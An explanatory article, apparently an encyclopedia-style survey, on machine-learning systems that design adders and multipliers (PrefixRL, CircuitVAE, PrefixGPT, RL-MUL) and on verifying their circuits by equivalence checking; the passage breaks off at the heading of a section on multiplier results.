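# Arithmetic circuits and logic netlists designed by machine learning and verified by equivalence checking

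## How circuits are described, improved and compared

An arithmetic circuit is a part of a chip that adds, multiplies or otherwise combines binary numbers. Engineers have been refining adders and multipliers since at least the 1960s, because chips contain so many of them that a small improvement to one design is repeated many times. Machine-learning systems now propose such designs too, and also rewrite the less regular logic around them. A neural network's designs aren't guaranteed to be correct, so chip designers don't trust them until a separate program has proved that the new circuit computes the same function as a description they already accept. Engineers already needed this step, called equivalence checking, before the learned systems existed, because a design passes through many programs, and often some hand edits, before manufacture, and any of them can introduce an error.

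### Netlists and and-inverter graphs

A logic gate turns one or more input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an inverter (NOT) flips its single input. A combinational circuit consists of gates and the wires between them, with no loops and no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. With n input bits and m output bits, it computes a function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}ᵐ; for example, an adder for two 32-bit numbers has n = 64.

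Real chips also contain registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next. *ABC* (Brayton and Mishchenko, 2010), a paper on the open-source synthesis and verification program of the same name, treats each register's output as an extra input to the surrounding logic and each register's input as an extra output. The logic between the registers is then combinational.

A netlist is a list of gates and the wires that connect them. One function has many netlists, and Mishchenko, in *Introduction to Logic Synthesis with ABC*, gives a small example with four inputs. Write ab for "a AND b", + for OR and c′ for "NOT c". The expressions ab + d(ac′ + bc) and ac′(b + d) + bc(a + d) look different, and they lead to different netlists:

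```
Netlist 1                    Netlist 2
n1 = a AND b                 m1 = a AND (NOT c)
n2 = a AND (NOT c)           m2 = b OR d
n3 = b AND c                 m3 = m1 AND m2
n4 = n2 OR n3                m4 = b AND c
n5 = d AND n4                m5 = a OR d
F  = n1 OR n5                m6 = m4 AND m5
                             F  = m3 OR m6
```

An optimizer is any program, learned or hand-written, that proposes a new circuit or a change to one. Suppose a faulty optimizer turns netlist 2 into netlist 3 by deleting the gate m5 and wiring the input a directly into m6. The three netlists can be compared with a truth table, which lists the output of each for every possible input.

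| abcd | Netlist 1 | Netlist 2 | Netlist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the other ten rows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Netlists 1 and 2 agree in all sixteen rows, so they compute the same function. Netlist 3 is wrong in one row.

Synthesis programs usually work on a more uniform kind of netlist, the and-inverter graph (AIG), which contains only two-input AND gates and inversions. These can also express OR, since x OR y is the same as NOT(NOT x AND NOT y). The graph stores inversions as marks on wires rather than as separate gates, so each OR gate above becomes one AND gate with inverted wires. Brayton and Mishchenko use the number of AND gates as a first measure of a circuit's area, and the number of gates on the longest path from input to output (its levels) as a first measure of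 its delay. Netlist 1 has 6 gates and 4 levels, while netlist 2 has 7 gates and 3 levels.

### Synthesis, area and delay

Logic synthesis is the automatic translation of a circuit description into an optimized netlist of available cells. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (Yu and Ren, 2026) divides it into two phases. Logic optimization restructures the network to make it smaller or shallower without changing its function. Technology mapping then builds the result from standard cells, the ready-made gates in a manufacturer's library. Both problems are NP-hard, so in practice no known method finds the best answer for large circuits in reasonable time. Synthesis tools therefore rely on rules of thumb that experts have tuned over decades, and a learned search may well find improvements that those rules miss.

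Once a circuit consists of real cells, its area is the silicon it occupies, in square micrometres, and its delay is the time its slowest path takes, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Gate counts predict these only roughly. In the open Nangate45 library, a two-input NAND cell (an AND with its output inverted) takes 21 picoseconds and a two-input XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, takes 53.5. Inversions don't count towards an AIG's size or depth, but many become physical inverters after mapping. In *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved inversions without changing any AND gates, so size and depth stayed the same. The mapped delay of a square-root circuit still fell by 3.86%, although the average gain on arithmetic circuits was only about half a percent.

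Reducing a circuit's area usually increases its delay, and reducing its delay usually increases its area. One design dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other known design dominates, so choosing a smaller design on the front always means accepting a longer delay. Netlists 1 and 2 are both on the front of their tiny example. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example, using a Huawei system in which a language model rewrites circuit descriptions. The system started with a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers that had an area of 116 square micrometres and a delay of 1,530 picoseconds. Runs that aimed for small area reduced it to 84 square micrometres, but their circuits were slower than those from runs that aimed for speed. The speed runs reduced the delay to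 1,134 picoseconds but used more area. Combining the results of both kinds of run gave a broader front than either kind alone. After further stages of conventional optimization, the smallest design had an area of 77 square micrometres and the fastest had a delay of 949 picoseconds.

### What equivalence means

To compare circuits one needs a reference circuit: the trusted description of the wanted function, which engineers also call the "golden" design. It can be slow and bulky, since nobody intends to manufacture it. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, allow it to be a truth table or an unoptimized design. If R is the reference circuit and C the proposed one, both with n inputs, they are equivalent when

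for all x in {0,1}ⁿ, C(x) = R(x).

The definition does not depend on the internal structure of the two circuits or on how C was produced. A single input on which the outputs differ, called a counterexample, refutes equivalence, even if the outputs agree on the other fifteen rows of a sixteen-row truth table. For circuits with registers, the outputs must agree for every sequence of inputs from the starting state, which is harder to establish.

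Truth tables are a practical way to check equivalence only for small circuits. Mishchenko puts the limit at about 16 inputs, or 65,536 rows, and a 32-bit adder would need 2⁶⁴ rows, roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹. For larger circuits, tools typically join C and R into a third circuit, called a miter, which outputs 1 exactly when the two disagree. A SAT solver then either finds an input that makes the miter output 1 or proves that none exists.

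### The loop of proposing, checking and scoring

These parts work in a loop. The optimizer proposes a circuit, and the check, meaning whatever test a proposal must pass, accepts or rejects it. A cost estimator, usually a synthesis tool, then computes the area, delay or power of each accepted circuit, and the optimizer uses this score to guide its next proposal.

Chang, Kim and Shin (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, built a loop of this kind to save power. Their language model edits a design's source code so that the clock signal no longer reaches registers whose contents are not about to change. An equivalence checker for circuits with registers compares each edited version with the original. If the two are equivalent, a synthesis tool produces a netlist and a simulation estimates its power. The system keeps the edit if the circuit uses less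 power than the last accepted version, is at most 10% larger in area than the original and still runs at the required clock speed. Otherwise the model receives the error messages or the power, area and timing results and tries again, up to ten times. Power fell by an average of 23.6% across five designs, each simulated under three workloads.

Netlists need to be checked before they are scored. Netlist 3 is incorrect, but with 6 gates and 3 levels it dominates both correct netlists, so a search that compared only gates and levels would keep it and build on it. Yu and Ren faced the same risk on a larger scale when they let language-model agents rewrite the source code of the ABC program. One faulty rule in a synthesis tool can silently corrupt the netlists it produces and make them look like improvements. Their system therefore runs equivalence checks after every code change and before any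 measurement.

The score is also less final than the equivalence verdict. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one design, a memory-card controller, met its timing target after synthesis but missed it by 4 picoseconds after a later tool laid out the clock wiring. Such errors reduce performance somewhat, and later stages can often repair them, but if the equivalence check wrongly accepts a circuit, the chip computes wrong results.

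Several optimizers in this field use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A program called the agent starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. In *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), the state is a prefix graph, a diagram of the order in which an adder combines carry information from its bit positions. An action adds or deletes one node, and the reward is the resulting decrease in area and delay. For each state s and action a, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less (0.75 in *PrefixRL*). Apart from some random exploration during training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the sum includes later rewards,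 the agent can accept a step that temporarily makes the adder worse if good steps tend to follow it.

### Three routes to a correct circuit

A search can be restricted so that it builds only correct circuits. After every action in PrefixRL, a repair procedure adds any node the graph now lacks, so each state is a legal prefix graph, and every legal prefix graph describes a working adder. In principle, individual proposals then need no check, provided that the mathematical argument about legal graphs and the code that writes a graph out as gates are both correct. Conventional synthesis works in a similar way. *DAG-Aware AIG Rewriting* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and Brayton, 2006) improves AIGs by swapping small pieces with at most four inputs for precomputed pieces with the same function, which leaves the function of the whole circuit unchanged. For example, the product abc can take the form a(bc),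 with two gates, or (ab)(ac), with three, but the second form adds only one gate when the circuit already computes ab and ac for other purposes. Although every such swap is safe in theory, the three researchers still ran an equivalence checker on the finished netlists, which was sensible because the program could have contained bugs.

Alternatively, the optimizer can propose any circuit, and a prover checks each proposal afterwards. In *From Generation to Discovery* (2026), a generative model produces 32-bit adders, and a SAT solver searches for two numbers a and b for which the candidate's output differs from a + b. If the solver proves that there are none, the adder is correct for all 2⁶⁴ input pairs, however it was generated. For some circuits, though, the proof does not finish in any reasonable time.

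The remaining method is simulation, which runs the circuit on chosen inputs and compares the results with the reference. Simulating all inputs amounts to a proof. Arnold and colleagues could do this for their 16-bit multiplier, which has 2³² input pairs, about 4.3 billion. They tested each candidate on some 18.9 million pairs during the search, and tested every reported design on the Pareto front on all pairs. Their 32-bit floating-point adder has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, and they tested each candidate on 16 million of them, about one in a trillion.

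In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a 64-bit adder passed 6.5 million random tests without an error, which by a standard statistical rule bounds its error rate at 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. The paper treats this as a formal guarantee. That seems too strong a claim, because the bound would still permit errors on about 10³² of the adder's 2¹²⁸ input pairs. Random tests are also likely to miss rare faults. For example, a fault that appears only when a carry travels from the lowest bit through all the others would show up once in 2⁶⁵ tests. The better reason to trust this adder is that it chains together small three-input units, whose truth tables anyone can check in full. Shen and colleagues add that a malicious supplier can deliberately hide a fault behind a rare input, and sampling offers little protection against that.

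Many systems run quick tests during the search and a stronger check on the final design. For 14 smaller design problems, Arnold and colleagues tested each candidate on at least 10,000 inputs as the search ran, then ran equivalence checkers on the best designs. The exceptions were two 32-bit multipliers, for which they fell back on simulating a million inputs.

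## Learned search for adders

The simplest adder circuit, the ripple-carry adder, works the way people add on paper, from right to left, because each column can pass a carry to the next. It is small but slow, since in a 64-bit adder a carry may have to travel through all 64 positions before the last sum bit is ready. A prefix adder reduces this delay by working out the carries for several groups of positions at once and then combining the groups. Designers can choose the groups in an enormous number of ways, which produce circuits with different areas and delays.

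### The carry operator

Number the bit positions from 0 on the right, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two bits in position i. The position generates a carry if both bits are 1, and it propagates an incoming carry if exactly one of them is 1. With products for AND and + for OR, as before, each position has two bits:

gᵢ = aᵢbᵢ and pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ.

A carry leaves position i if the position generates one, or if a carry arrives from the right and the position propagates it:

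cᵢ = gᵢ + pᵢcᵢ₋₁, with c₀ = g₀.

The sum bit is sᵢ = pᵢ XOR cᵢ₋₁, except that s₀ = p₀.

A group of neighbouring positions also has a generate bit and a propagate bit. Suppose that one group has the pair (g₁, p₁) and the group to its right has (g₂, p₂). Together they generate a carry if the left group does, or if the right group generates one and the left group propagates it. They propagate a carry only if both groups do. The carry operator ∘ expresses this rule:

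(g₁, p₁) ∘ (g₂, p₂) = (g₁ + p₁g₂, p₁p₂).

The operator is associative, meaning that the placing of brackets does not affect the result. For three groups, the two possible bracketings give

((g₁, p₁) ∘ (g₂, p₂)) ∘ (g₃, p₃) = (g₁ + p₁g₂ + p₁p₂g₃, p₁p₂p₃),

(g₁, p₁) ∘ ((g₂, p₂) ∘ (g₃, p₃)) = (g₁ + p₁(g₂ + p₂g₃), p₁p₂p₃).

These are equal because p₁(g₂ + p₂g₃) = p₁g₂ + p₁p₂g₃. But the groups must stay in order, since swapping two can change the result.

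A prefix graph shows where an adder applies the operator. Node i:j holds the pair for positions i down to j. A legal graph has an input node i:i and an output node i:0 for every position i. Every node except the inputs has two parents, an upper parent i:k and a lower parent (k−1):j, which together cover its positions exactly once.

Every legal prefix graph therefore adds correctly. Each input node holds the pair for its own position. If both parents of a node hold the correct pairs, so does the node, because associativity makes the result independent of where the positions are split. Parents always cover fewer positions than their child, so by induction every node in the graph holds the correct pair. Node i:0 then holds the generate bit for positions i down to 0. This bit is the carry cᵢ, because combining the positions one at a time from the right gives the formula for cᵢ above, and any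 other bracketing gives the same result.

Take 11 + 6, which is 1011 + 0110 in binary. Position 1 generates a carry, and the other three positions propagate. Their pairs are x₃ = (0,1), x₂ = (0,1), x₁ = (1,0) and x₀ = (0,1). Here are two legal graphs for the sum:

```
Serial graph                      Parallel graph
1:0 = x1 ∘ x0    = (1,0)          1:0 = x1 ∘ x0    = (1,0)
2:0 = x2 ∘ (1:0) = (1,0)          3:2 = x3 ∘ x2    = (0,1)
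3:0 = x3 ∘ (2:0) = (1,0)          2:0 = x2 ∘ (1:0) = (1,0)
                                  3:0 = (3:2) ∘ (1:0) = (1,0)
```

Both graphs give the carries c₀ = 0 and c₁ = c₂ = c₃ = 1. The sum bits from position 3 down to 0 are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and with the final carry in front the result is 10001, or 17. The serial graph has three nodes on three levels. The parallel graph has four nodes on two levels, because it can compute 3:2 and 1:0 at the same time. The difference grows with width. A 64-bit ripple-carry graph has 63 nodes on 63 levels, while the Sklansky graph, a human design from 1960, has 192 nodes on 6 levels.

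### How PrefixRL edits a graph

NVIDIA researchers first presented PrefixRL at a conference in 2021. It represents an N-bit graph as an N×N grid, in which a mark in row i and column j stands for node i:j. Inputs lie on the diagonal, outputs fill the first column, and the squares above the diagonal stay empty. Its agent controls the remaining (N−1)(N−2)/2 squares, which number 3 for a 4-bit adder, 465 for 32 bits and 1,953 for 64 bits. Each training episode starts from either the ripple-carry graph, which has the fewest nodes, or the Sklansky graph, which has the fewest levels.

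An edit can leave a node without a lower parent. For example, the agent might add node 3:1 to the serial graph above. The repair procedure, which Roy and colleagues call legalization, takes as the node's upper parent the nearest existing node to its right in the same grid row, here the input 3:3. The lower parent must then be 2:1, which does not exist, so the procedure adds it. Lower parents have a smaller row number than their children, so a single sweep from row N−1 down to row 0 finds every gap. The agent may not add a node that already exists. It also may not delete a node that serves as another node's lower parent, because the repair would restore it.

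To score a graph, the system first writes it out as a netlist of Nangate45 cells. OpenPhySyn, an open-source synthesis tool, then resizes gates, duplicates some of them and inserts buffers (cells that strengthen a signal) to meet a given delay target. A tight target makes the tool spend more area, so a single graph can yield many circuits. Roy and colleagues ran the tool at four delay targets and interpolated a curve of area against delay. On this curve they chose the point that was best for the agent's own weighting of the two costs. The reward keeps the two costs apart:

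r = (area before − area after, delay before − delay after).

The agent's neural network estimates future reductions in area and delay separately. The agent combines these estimates in a weighted sum only when it chooses an action. Combining the rewards earlier would prevent the network from distinguishing improvements in area from improvements in delay, even though the two usually require different structures.

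The network learns by double deep Q-learning. After each step, it adjusts its estimate for the action just taken towards a target, r + γQ(next graph, best next action). The highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so a network that both picks the next action and estimates its value overestimates values. Double Q-learning therefore uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy to estimate its value. Roy and colleagues updated the copy every 60 training steps.

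Synthesis takes most of the computing time. Synthesizing a 64-bit graph at the four targets took about 36 seconds, and a training run needed 5 × 10⁵ steps. The researchers ran 192 parallel processes and reused stored results when a graph came up again, which cut training from an estimated 44 days to about 5. According to NVIDIA's blog post about the project, *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 GPU hours.

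### The adders PrefixRL found

Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 different weightings of area and delay, synthesized the resulting adders at 40 delay targets, and compared them with three classic human designs and with adders from earlier search programs. At equal delay, the new adders were up to 16.0% smaller for 32 bits and up to 30.2% smaller for 64 bits, with the largest savings at very tight delay targets. The 32-bit adders saved only 2% to 8% at more relaxed targets, while the 64-bit adders saved 12% to 20% in the middle of their delay range.

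PrefixRL was trained with an open-source tool and an older 45-nanometre cell library, so it was uncertain whether its gains would hold in industrial use. The researchers took seven of its best adders and synthesized them with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre library. They compared the results with classic designs and the commercial tool's own adders at 12 delay targets. PrefixRL's adders had lower area and delay than the tool's own at every target except the lowest. That is a good result for circuits designed with a different tool and library, but designers are most likely to want a special adder when they need very low delay.

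A further experiment tested whether the agents needed the slow synthesis step. Roy and colleagues trained other agents to design 32-bit adders using a simple formula in which each node has an area of 1 and a delay of 1 + 0.5 × fanout, where fanout is the number of nodes that use its output. By this formula, the agents' adders beat every published adder from simulated annealing, a method that makes random edits and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. At the lowest delay, their area was 11.7% smaller. After real synthesis, however, the Sklansky adder and adders from an older search program reached lower delays with less area, although they had scored worse on the formula. The agents had learned to minimize the formula well, but it described real circuits poorly. Agents trained with synthesis still produced the best circuits.

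### The circuits in NVIDIA's Hopper chips

NVIDIA says in its post that Hopper, a generation of its graphics processors, contains "nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits". An instance is one copy of a circuit on the chip, so there may be far fewer than 13,000 different designs. The company does not say how many designs there are, or how many of the copies are adders rather than other prefix circuits such as incrementers and encoders.

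NVIDIA's post and Roy and colleagues' paper both rely on the repair procedure for correctness. Neither describes an equivalence check or any other verification of the circuits that went into Hopper. NVIDIA very probably did check them, since chip companies routinely run equivalence checks before manufacture. The check is needed even when the graphs are legal, because the synthesis tool modifies the gates afterwards.

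### Finding good adders with fewer syntheses

Because synthesis is so slow, later researchers have mostly tried to find good adders with fewer runs of the tool. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024) searches over lists of numbers rather than editing graphs node by node. It trains a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a grid into such a list and a decoder network turns a list back into a grid. Another network predicts an adder's cost from its list. Because the numbers vary continuously, the system can calculate which small changes would lower the predicted cost, make them, and repeat. It then decodes the new lists, adds missing parents as PrefixRL does, synthesizes the adders and retrains all the networks on the results.

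The cost predictor is accurate only for adders similar to those in its training data. When the search ran freely, it moved far away from that data and arrived at adders with a low predicted cost and a high real one. This is the same weakness that appeared in PrefixRL's experiment with the formula. Song and colleagues countered it by minimizing

predicted cost(z) − λ log P(z),

where z is the list of numbers, P(z) is a bell-shaped probability that is highest where most of the training adders lie, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids unfamiliar designs. With λ too low, the search exploited the predictor's errors, and with λ too high it hardly explored.

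Song and colleagues also designed 31-bit adders for a real chip's datapath, using the actual arrival times of its input bits. After synthesis with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre library, these adders dominated both the tool's own designs and the common human ones. The team relied on the repaired graphs for correctness and described no equivalence check. They applied the same method to a circuit that converts Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in one bit, to ordinary binary. The proof of correctness requires only an associative operator, so it also holds for the converter.

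Lai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs*, kept PrefixRL's edits and its repair procedure but replaced the Q-network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree in which each point s is a prefix graph and each branch is an edit. To decide where to continue, it follows the branches with the highest score

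W(s) = √(ln N(parent of s) / N(s)) + cV(s).

N is the number of visits, so the square-root term is larger for graphs that the search has rarely tried. V(s) is a weighted sum of the average and the best result among all graphs reached from s, and the constant c sets the balance between V(s) and the square-root term.

Lai and colleagues also sped up scoring with a fast version of the synthesis that skips wire routing, takes about a tenth of the time and still estimates delay with 95% accuracy. The system scores 5,000 adders this way and runs the full synthesis only on the best 500. When they gave PrefixRL the same two-stage scoring, its results also improved considerably, so the tree search accounts for only part of their gains.

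In a separate test, the tree search ignored synthesis and minimized the number of nodes for a given number of levels. Marc Snir proved that nodes plus levels is at least 2N − 2 for an N-bit graph, so a 128-bit graph with 10 levels needs at least 244 nodes. The best earlier design had 245 nodes, and the tree search found one with the minimum of 244.

Lai and colleagues also applied the method to multipliers, where a prefix adder sums the two rows left by the compressor tree. They optimized the compressor tree with a second reinforcement-learning agent, then the adder with tree search, and repeated this cycle three times. They report up to 33% less delay and up to 45% less area than RL-MUL, an earlier learned system for multipliers. Most of this seems to come from a better synthesis procedure. With the older procedure, their agent's fastest 16-bit multiplier had a delay of 1.128 nanoseconds,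 against 1.133 for RL-MUL. The new procedure reduced the delay to 0.739, and tree search reduced it further to 0.714 but increased the area by 16%. The default multiplier in the open-source synthesis tool Yosys is a stronger baseline. At 64 bits, the fastest learned design had 8% less delay than the default and was 6% smaller. The learned designs also kept their advantage in a 7-nanometre library without changes.

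### Adders from transformers and language models

The results of PrefixRL and the tree search both depend on the graph they start from. In *PrefixGPT*, Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026) had each program search for 32-bit graphs with at most 7 levels. The smallest graph PrefixRL found had 77 nodes when it started from the Sklansky design and 128 when it started from Kogge-Stone. It found no graph within the limit when it started from the Brent-Kung design. PrefixGPT can work without a starting design, and its smallest graphs had 57 to 61 nodes in every case.

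PrefixGPT uses a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to write a graph as a sequence of nodes, row by row. The parallel graph for 11 + 6 becomes 0:0, 1:1, 1:0, 2:2, 2:0, 3:3, 3:2, 3:0. Before each choice, a mask sets the probability of every illegal node to zero. After 3:3, for example, the network can choose 3:2 or 3:0 but not 3:1, because 3:1 needs the lower parent 2:1, which is not in row 2. PrefixRL would allow 3:1 and add the missing node, which can increase area.

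Ding and colleagues first trained the network on a million random legal adders, then rewarded it for designs with a low product of area and delay. After the first stage, the network produced legal graphs nearly 100% of the time even without the mask. They still kept the mask throughout the second stage, which was sensible because the network could otherwise produce an occasional illegal graph.

General-purpose language models have more difficulty generating whole graphs. In *PrefixAgent*, Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier system in which a language model writes out the complete adder. In their attempt, the model kept returning ripple-carry adders or copies of its starting design, and it produced no valid new designs above 16 bits. In PrefixAgent, the language model only selects each edit, and ordinary programs carry it out.

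The model begins with the backbone, the part of the graph that computes the last carry. Its edits apply the associative law, replacing (x ∘ y) ∘ z with x ∘ (y ∘ z). For 16 bits, this restriction cuts the number of possibilities from around 10⁴⁸ to fewer than 10⁷. A program then fills in the nodes for the other carries. In a second phase, the model receives timing reports from synthesis and speeds up slow paths by inserting nodes or duplicating a node that drives too many others. Zuo and colleagues produced the training examples by applying the associative law to simple backbones in every possible way and recording the steps that led to good results.

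After every edit in the second phase, PrefixAgent tests whether the graph is legal, which takes milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues also ran ABC's equivalence checker on all the adders they generated, so their results do not depend on the legality test alone. *AC-Refiner* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025), which designs multipliers, used PrefixRL's repair procedure on the final-stage adder and still formally verified each complete multiplier. This verification took place before synthesis, so it would not catch an error that the synthesis tool introduced.

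### How much better the newer systems are

All four groups that designed adders report better results than PrefixRL, but they ran it for different lengths of time:

| System | Evaluations allowed for PrefixRL | Result compared with PrefixRL |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitVAE (Song and colleagues) | under 70,000 | 64 bits, middle weighting: 12% less area and 2% less delay |
| Tree search (Lai and colleagues) | 1,000 full syntheses | up to 30% less area or 26% less delay |
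| PrefixGPT (Ding and colleagues) | 100,000 in each of ten runs per starting design | 48 bits: 15.1% lower product of area and delay |
| PrefixAgent (Zuo and colleagues) | 5,000 per delay target | 64 bits, lower half of the input bits arriving early: 13% less area at slightly lower delay |

PrefixRL's original 64-bit training took 500,000 steps. Every run in the table was shorter, and the one in Lai and colleagues' comparison had about 500 times fewer evaluations. The figures are good evidence that the newer systems find good adders sooner, but they don't show whether a fully trained PrefixRL would also lose. Song and colleagues' test is probably the fairest of the four, because it had a large simulation budget and several of the team had worked on PrefixRL. In that test, CircuitVAE matched PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder with roughly a third as many simulations as PrefixRL needed to reach it.

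The same test included a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good designs without a neural network. It beat PrefixRL at all three weightings of area and delay, though CircuitVAE beat both. A learned search is therefore not necessarily better than a simple one when the number of evaluations is limited.

The gains are smaller against a commercial tool. With a commercial design flow and a 32-nanometre library, PrefixAgent's adders were 3% to 6% smaller than the tool's own at almost the same delay. Zuo and colleagues then put their adders into an array of 256 multiply-and-add units, like those in AI chips. The area of the whole array fell by only 2.4% in the 8-bit version and 1.6% in the 16-bit version, because adders are just part of each unit.

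## Learned search for multipliers

The largest part of a multiplier by area is the compressor tree, which comes before a final adder, often a prefix adder. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025), which describes verification work at the chip designer Arm, divides a multiplier's work into generating many small products and summing them. Most learned search concentrates on the summing.

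### Partial products and compressors

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. Let a and b be N-bit numbers with bits aᵢ and bⱼ. Each pair of bits gives a partial product aᵢbⱼ, which needs one AND gate and adds 2ⁱ⁺ʲ to the product when it equals 1. An 8-bit multiplier has 64 partial products and a 16-bit multiplier has 256. Partial products with the same i + j form a column, such as the ones, twos or fours column.

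Adding up the rows one after another would be slow, because every addition would have to wait for its carries. A compressor tree avoids this by working on all columns at once. Its main component is the 3:2 compressor, also known as a full adder, which takes three bits x, y and z from one column and counts how many are 1. The count lies between 0 and 3, so two bits can express it:

x + y + z = 2·carry + sum.

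Here + means ordinary addition, not OR. The sum bit stays in the column, and the carry bit moves one column to the left, where a bit is worth twice as much. A 2:2 compressor, or half adder, does the same for two bits: x + y = 2·carry + sum. Once no column has more than two bits, the final-stage adder sums the two remaining rows.

A stage of 3:2 compressors turns every three rows into two. Giacomotto (2026), in *A Compression Tree Generation Method for High Performance VLSI Datapaths*, estimates how many stages are needed by repeatedly taking two thirds of the number of rows and rounding up. Sixteen rows shrink to 11, 8, 6, 4, 3 and then 2, in six stages.

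Take 7 × 7, or 111 × 111 in binary, where all nine partial products are 1. Two different trees can reduce them:

```
Worth of column        16   8   4   2   1

Partial products        1   1   1   1   1
                            1   1   1
                                1

Two-stage tree          1   1   1   1   1    = 31
                        1           1        = 18

One-stage tree          1   0   1   1   1    = 23
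                        1   1       1        = 26
```

Both trees put a 3:2 compressor on the three fours, which leaves one four and sends a carry to the eights. The two-stage tree then puts a second 3:2 compressor on the three eights, including this carry. The one-stage tree puts a 2:2 compressor on the original two eights without using the carry, which joins the remaining bit in that column. This tree is smaller and shallower, but its final-stage adder has two bits to add in the eights column instead of one. The final sums are 31 + 18 and 23 + 26, and both equal 49.

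### Why every legal tree preserves the product

Let V be the total worth of all the bits in the array. At the start,

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ 2ⁱ⁺ʲaᵢbⱼ = (Σᵢ 2ⁱaᵢ)(Σⱼ 2ʲbⱼ) = a × b.

V is the total value of the bits left to add, and it starts at a × b. A 3:2 compressor in the column worth 2ᵏ removes 2ᵏ(x + y + z) from V and adds back an equal amount, 2ᵏ⁺¹·carry + 2ᵏ·sum, so V stays the same. A 2:2 compressor also leaves V unchanged. After any number of compressors, in any order, the remaining bits are still worth a × b, and a correct final-stage adder outputs that number.

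The argument requires that each bit goes to exactly one place and that each carry moves exactly one column to the left. An optimizer can freely vary which bits of a column a compressor takes and how many compressors of each kind the tree contains, because the argument does not depend on either.

Some designers deliberately give up exact multiplication. *OpenACMv2* (2026) describes a search over approximate multipliers, with a choice of eight compressor types at each of nine positions. Approximate compressors sometimes miscount, so the system predicts how large the multiplier's errors will be. An equivalence check would not help, because it would reject any multiplier that made an error.

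### How RL-MUL edits a tree

*RL-MUL* (Zuo, Ouyang and Ma, 2023) applied reinforcement learning to exact compressor trees, and *RL-MUL 2.0* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added faster training. Both systems describe a tree by a matrix that gives the number of 3:2 compressors and the number of 2:2 compressors in each column. For the two-stage tree above, the 3:2 counts from left to right are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the 2:2 counts are all zero. For the one-stage tree, the 3:2 counts are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the 2:2 counts are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

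Many trees can share one matrix, because the matrix does not record the stage at which each compressor works. A fixed rule assigns each compressor to a stage. It starts from the rightmost column and uses the earliest stages it can, placing 3:2 compressors first. The neural network then receives the number of compressors of each type in each column and stage. Zuo and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁹ possible designs for 8-bit multipliers and 10²³ for 16-bit multipliers.

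The agent has four possible actions in each column:

| Action | Bits left in the column | Carries sent to the next column |
|---|---|---|
| Add a 2:2 compressor | one fewer | one more |
| Remove a 2:2 compressor | one more | one fewer |
| Replace a 3:2 with a 2:2 compressor | one more | no change |
| Replace a 2:2 with a 3:2 compressor | one fewer | no change |

Every column must end with one or two bits. Adding or removing a 3:2 compressor would change that number by two, always to a value that is not allowed, so the agent does not have these actions. With 2N columns there are 8N actions, or 128 for a 16-bit multiplier. A mask rules out actions that are currently impossible, such as removing a 2:2 compressor from a column that has none, and actions that would leave the column with zero or three bits.

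An action can still change the number of carries the next column receives, leaving that column with too many or too few bits. Suppose an edit to the fours column of the one-stage tree sends one more carry to the eights, so that three eights remain. The repair procedure, also called legalization, replaces the 2:2 compressor there with a 3:2 compressor, which leaves two. If the column had no 2:2 compressor, the procedure would add a 3:2 compressor and then check the next column, which would now receive an extra carry. When a column has no bits left, the procedure deletes a compressor instead. It moves left and stops at the first column that needs no repair.

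To score a tree, the system synthesizes it under four delay constraints and computes

cost = w_a(area₁ + … + area₄) + w_d(delay₁ + … + delay₄),

where w_a and w_d are the weights of area and delay. It first scales both measures by the values for a Wallace tree, a design from 1964 that compresses as many bits as possible at every stage. The reward is the cost before the edit minus the cost after it. Zuo and colleagues left out power because area predicted it well. They call the reward "Pareto-driven" because it covers several delay constraints. It is still a single number, though, so an agent trained with one pair of weights looks for one compromise between area and delay. PrefixRL, by contrast, kept the two rewards apart until it chose an action.

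The original RL-MUL learns Q-values, as PrefixRL does. RL-MUL 2.0 uses a method called advantage actor-critic, which has two networks. The actor assigns a probability to each legal edit, and the critic estimates v(s), the future reward to expect from tree s. If an edit leads from s to s′ and earns the reward r, its advantage is

r + γv(s′) − v(s).

A positive advantage means the edit turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to choose it. Four copies of the environment run in parallel, each with its own multiplier, and the system averages their updates. It also restricts edits that would add too many stages, since trees with more stages tended to be larger and slower.

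### What the search gained

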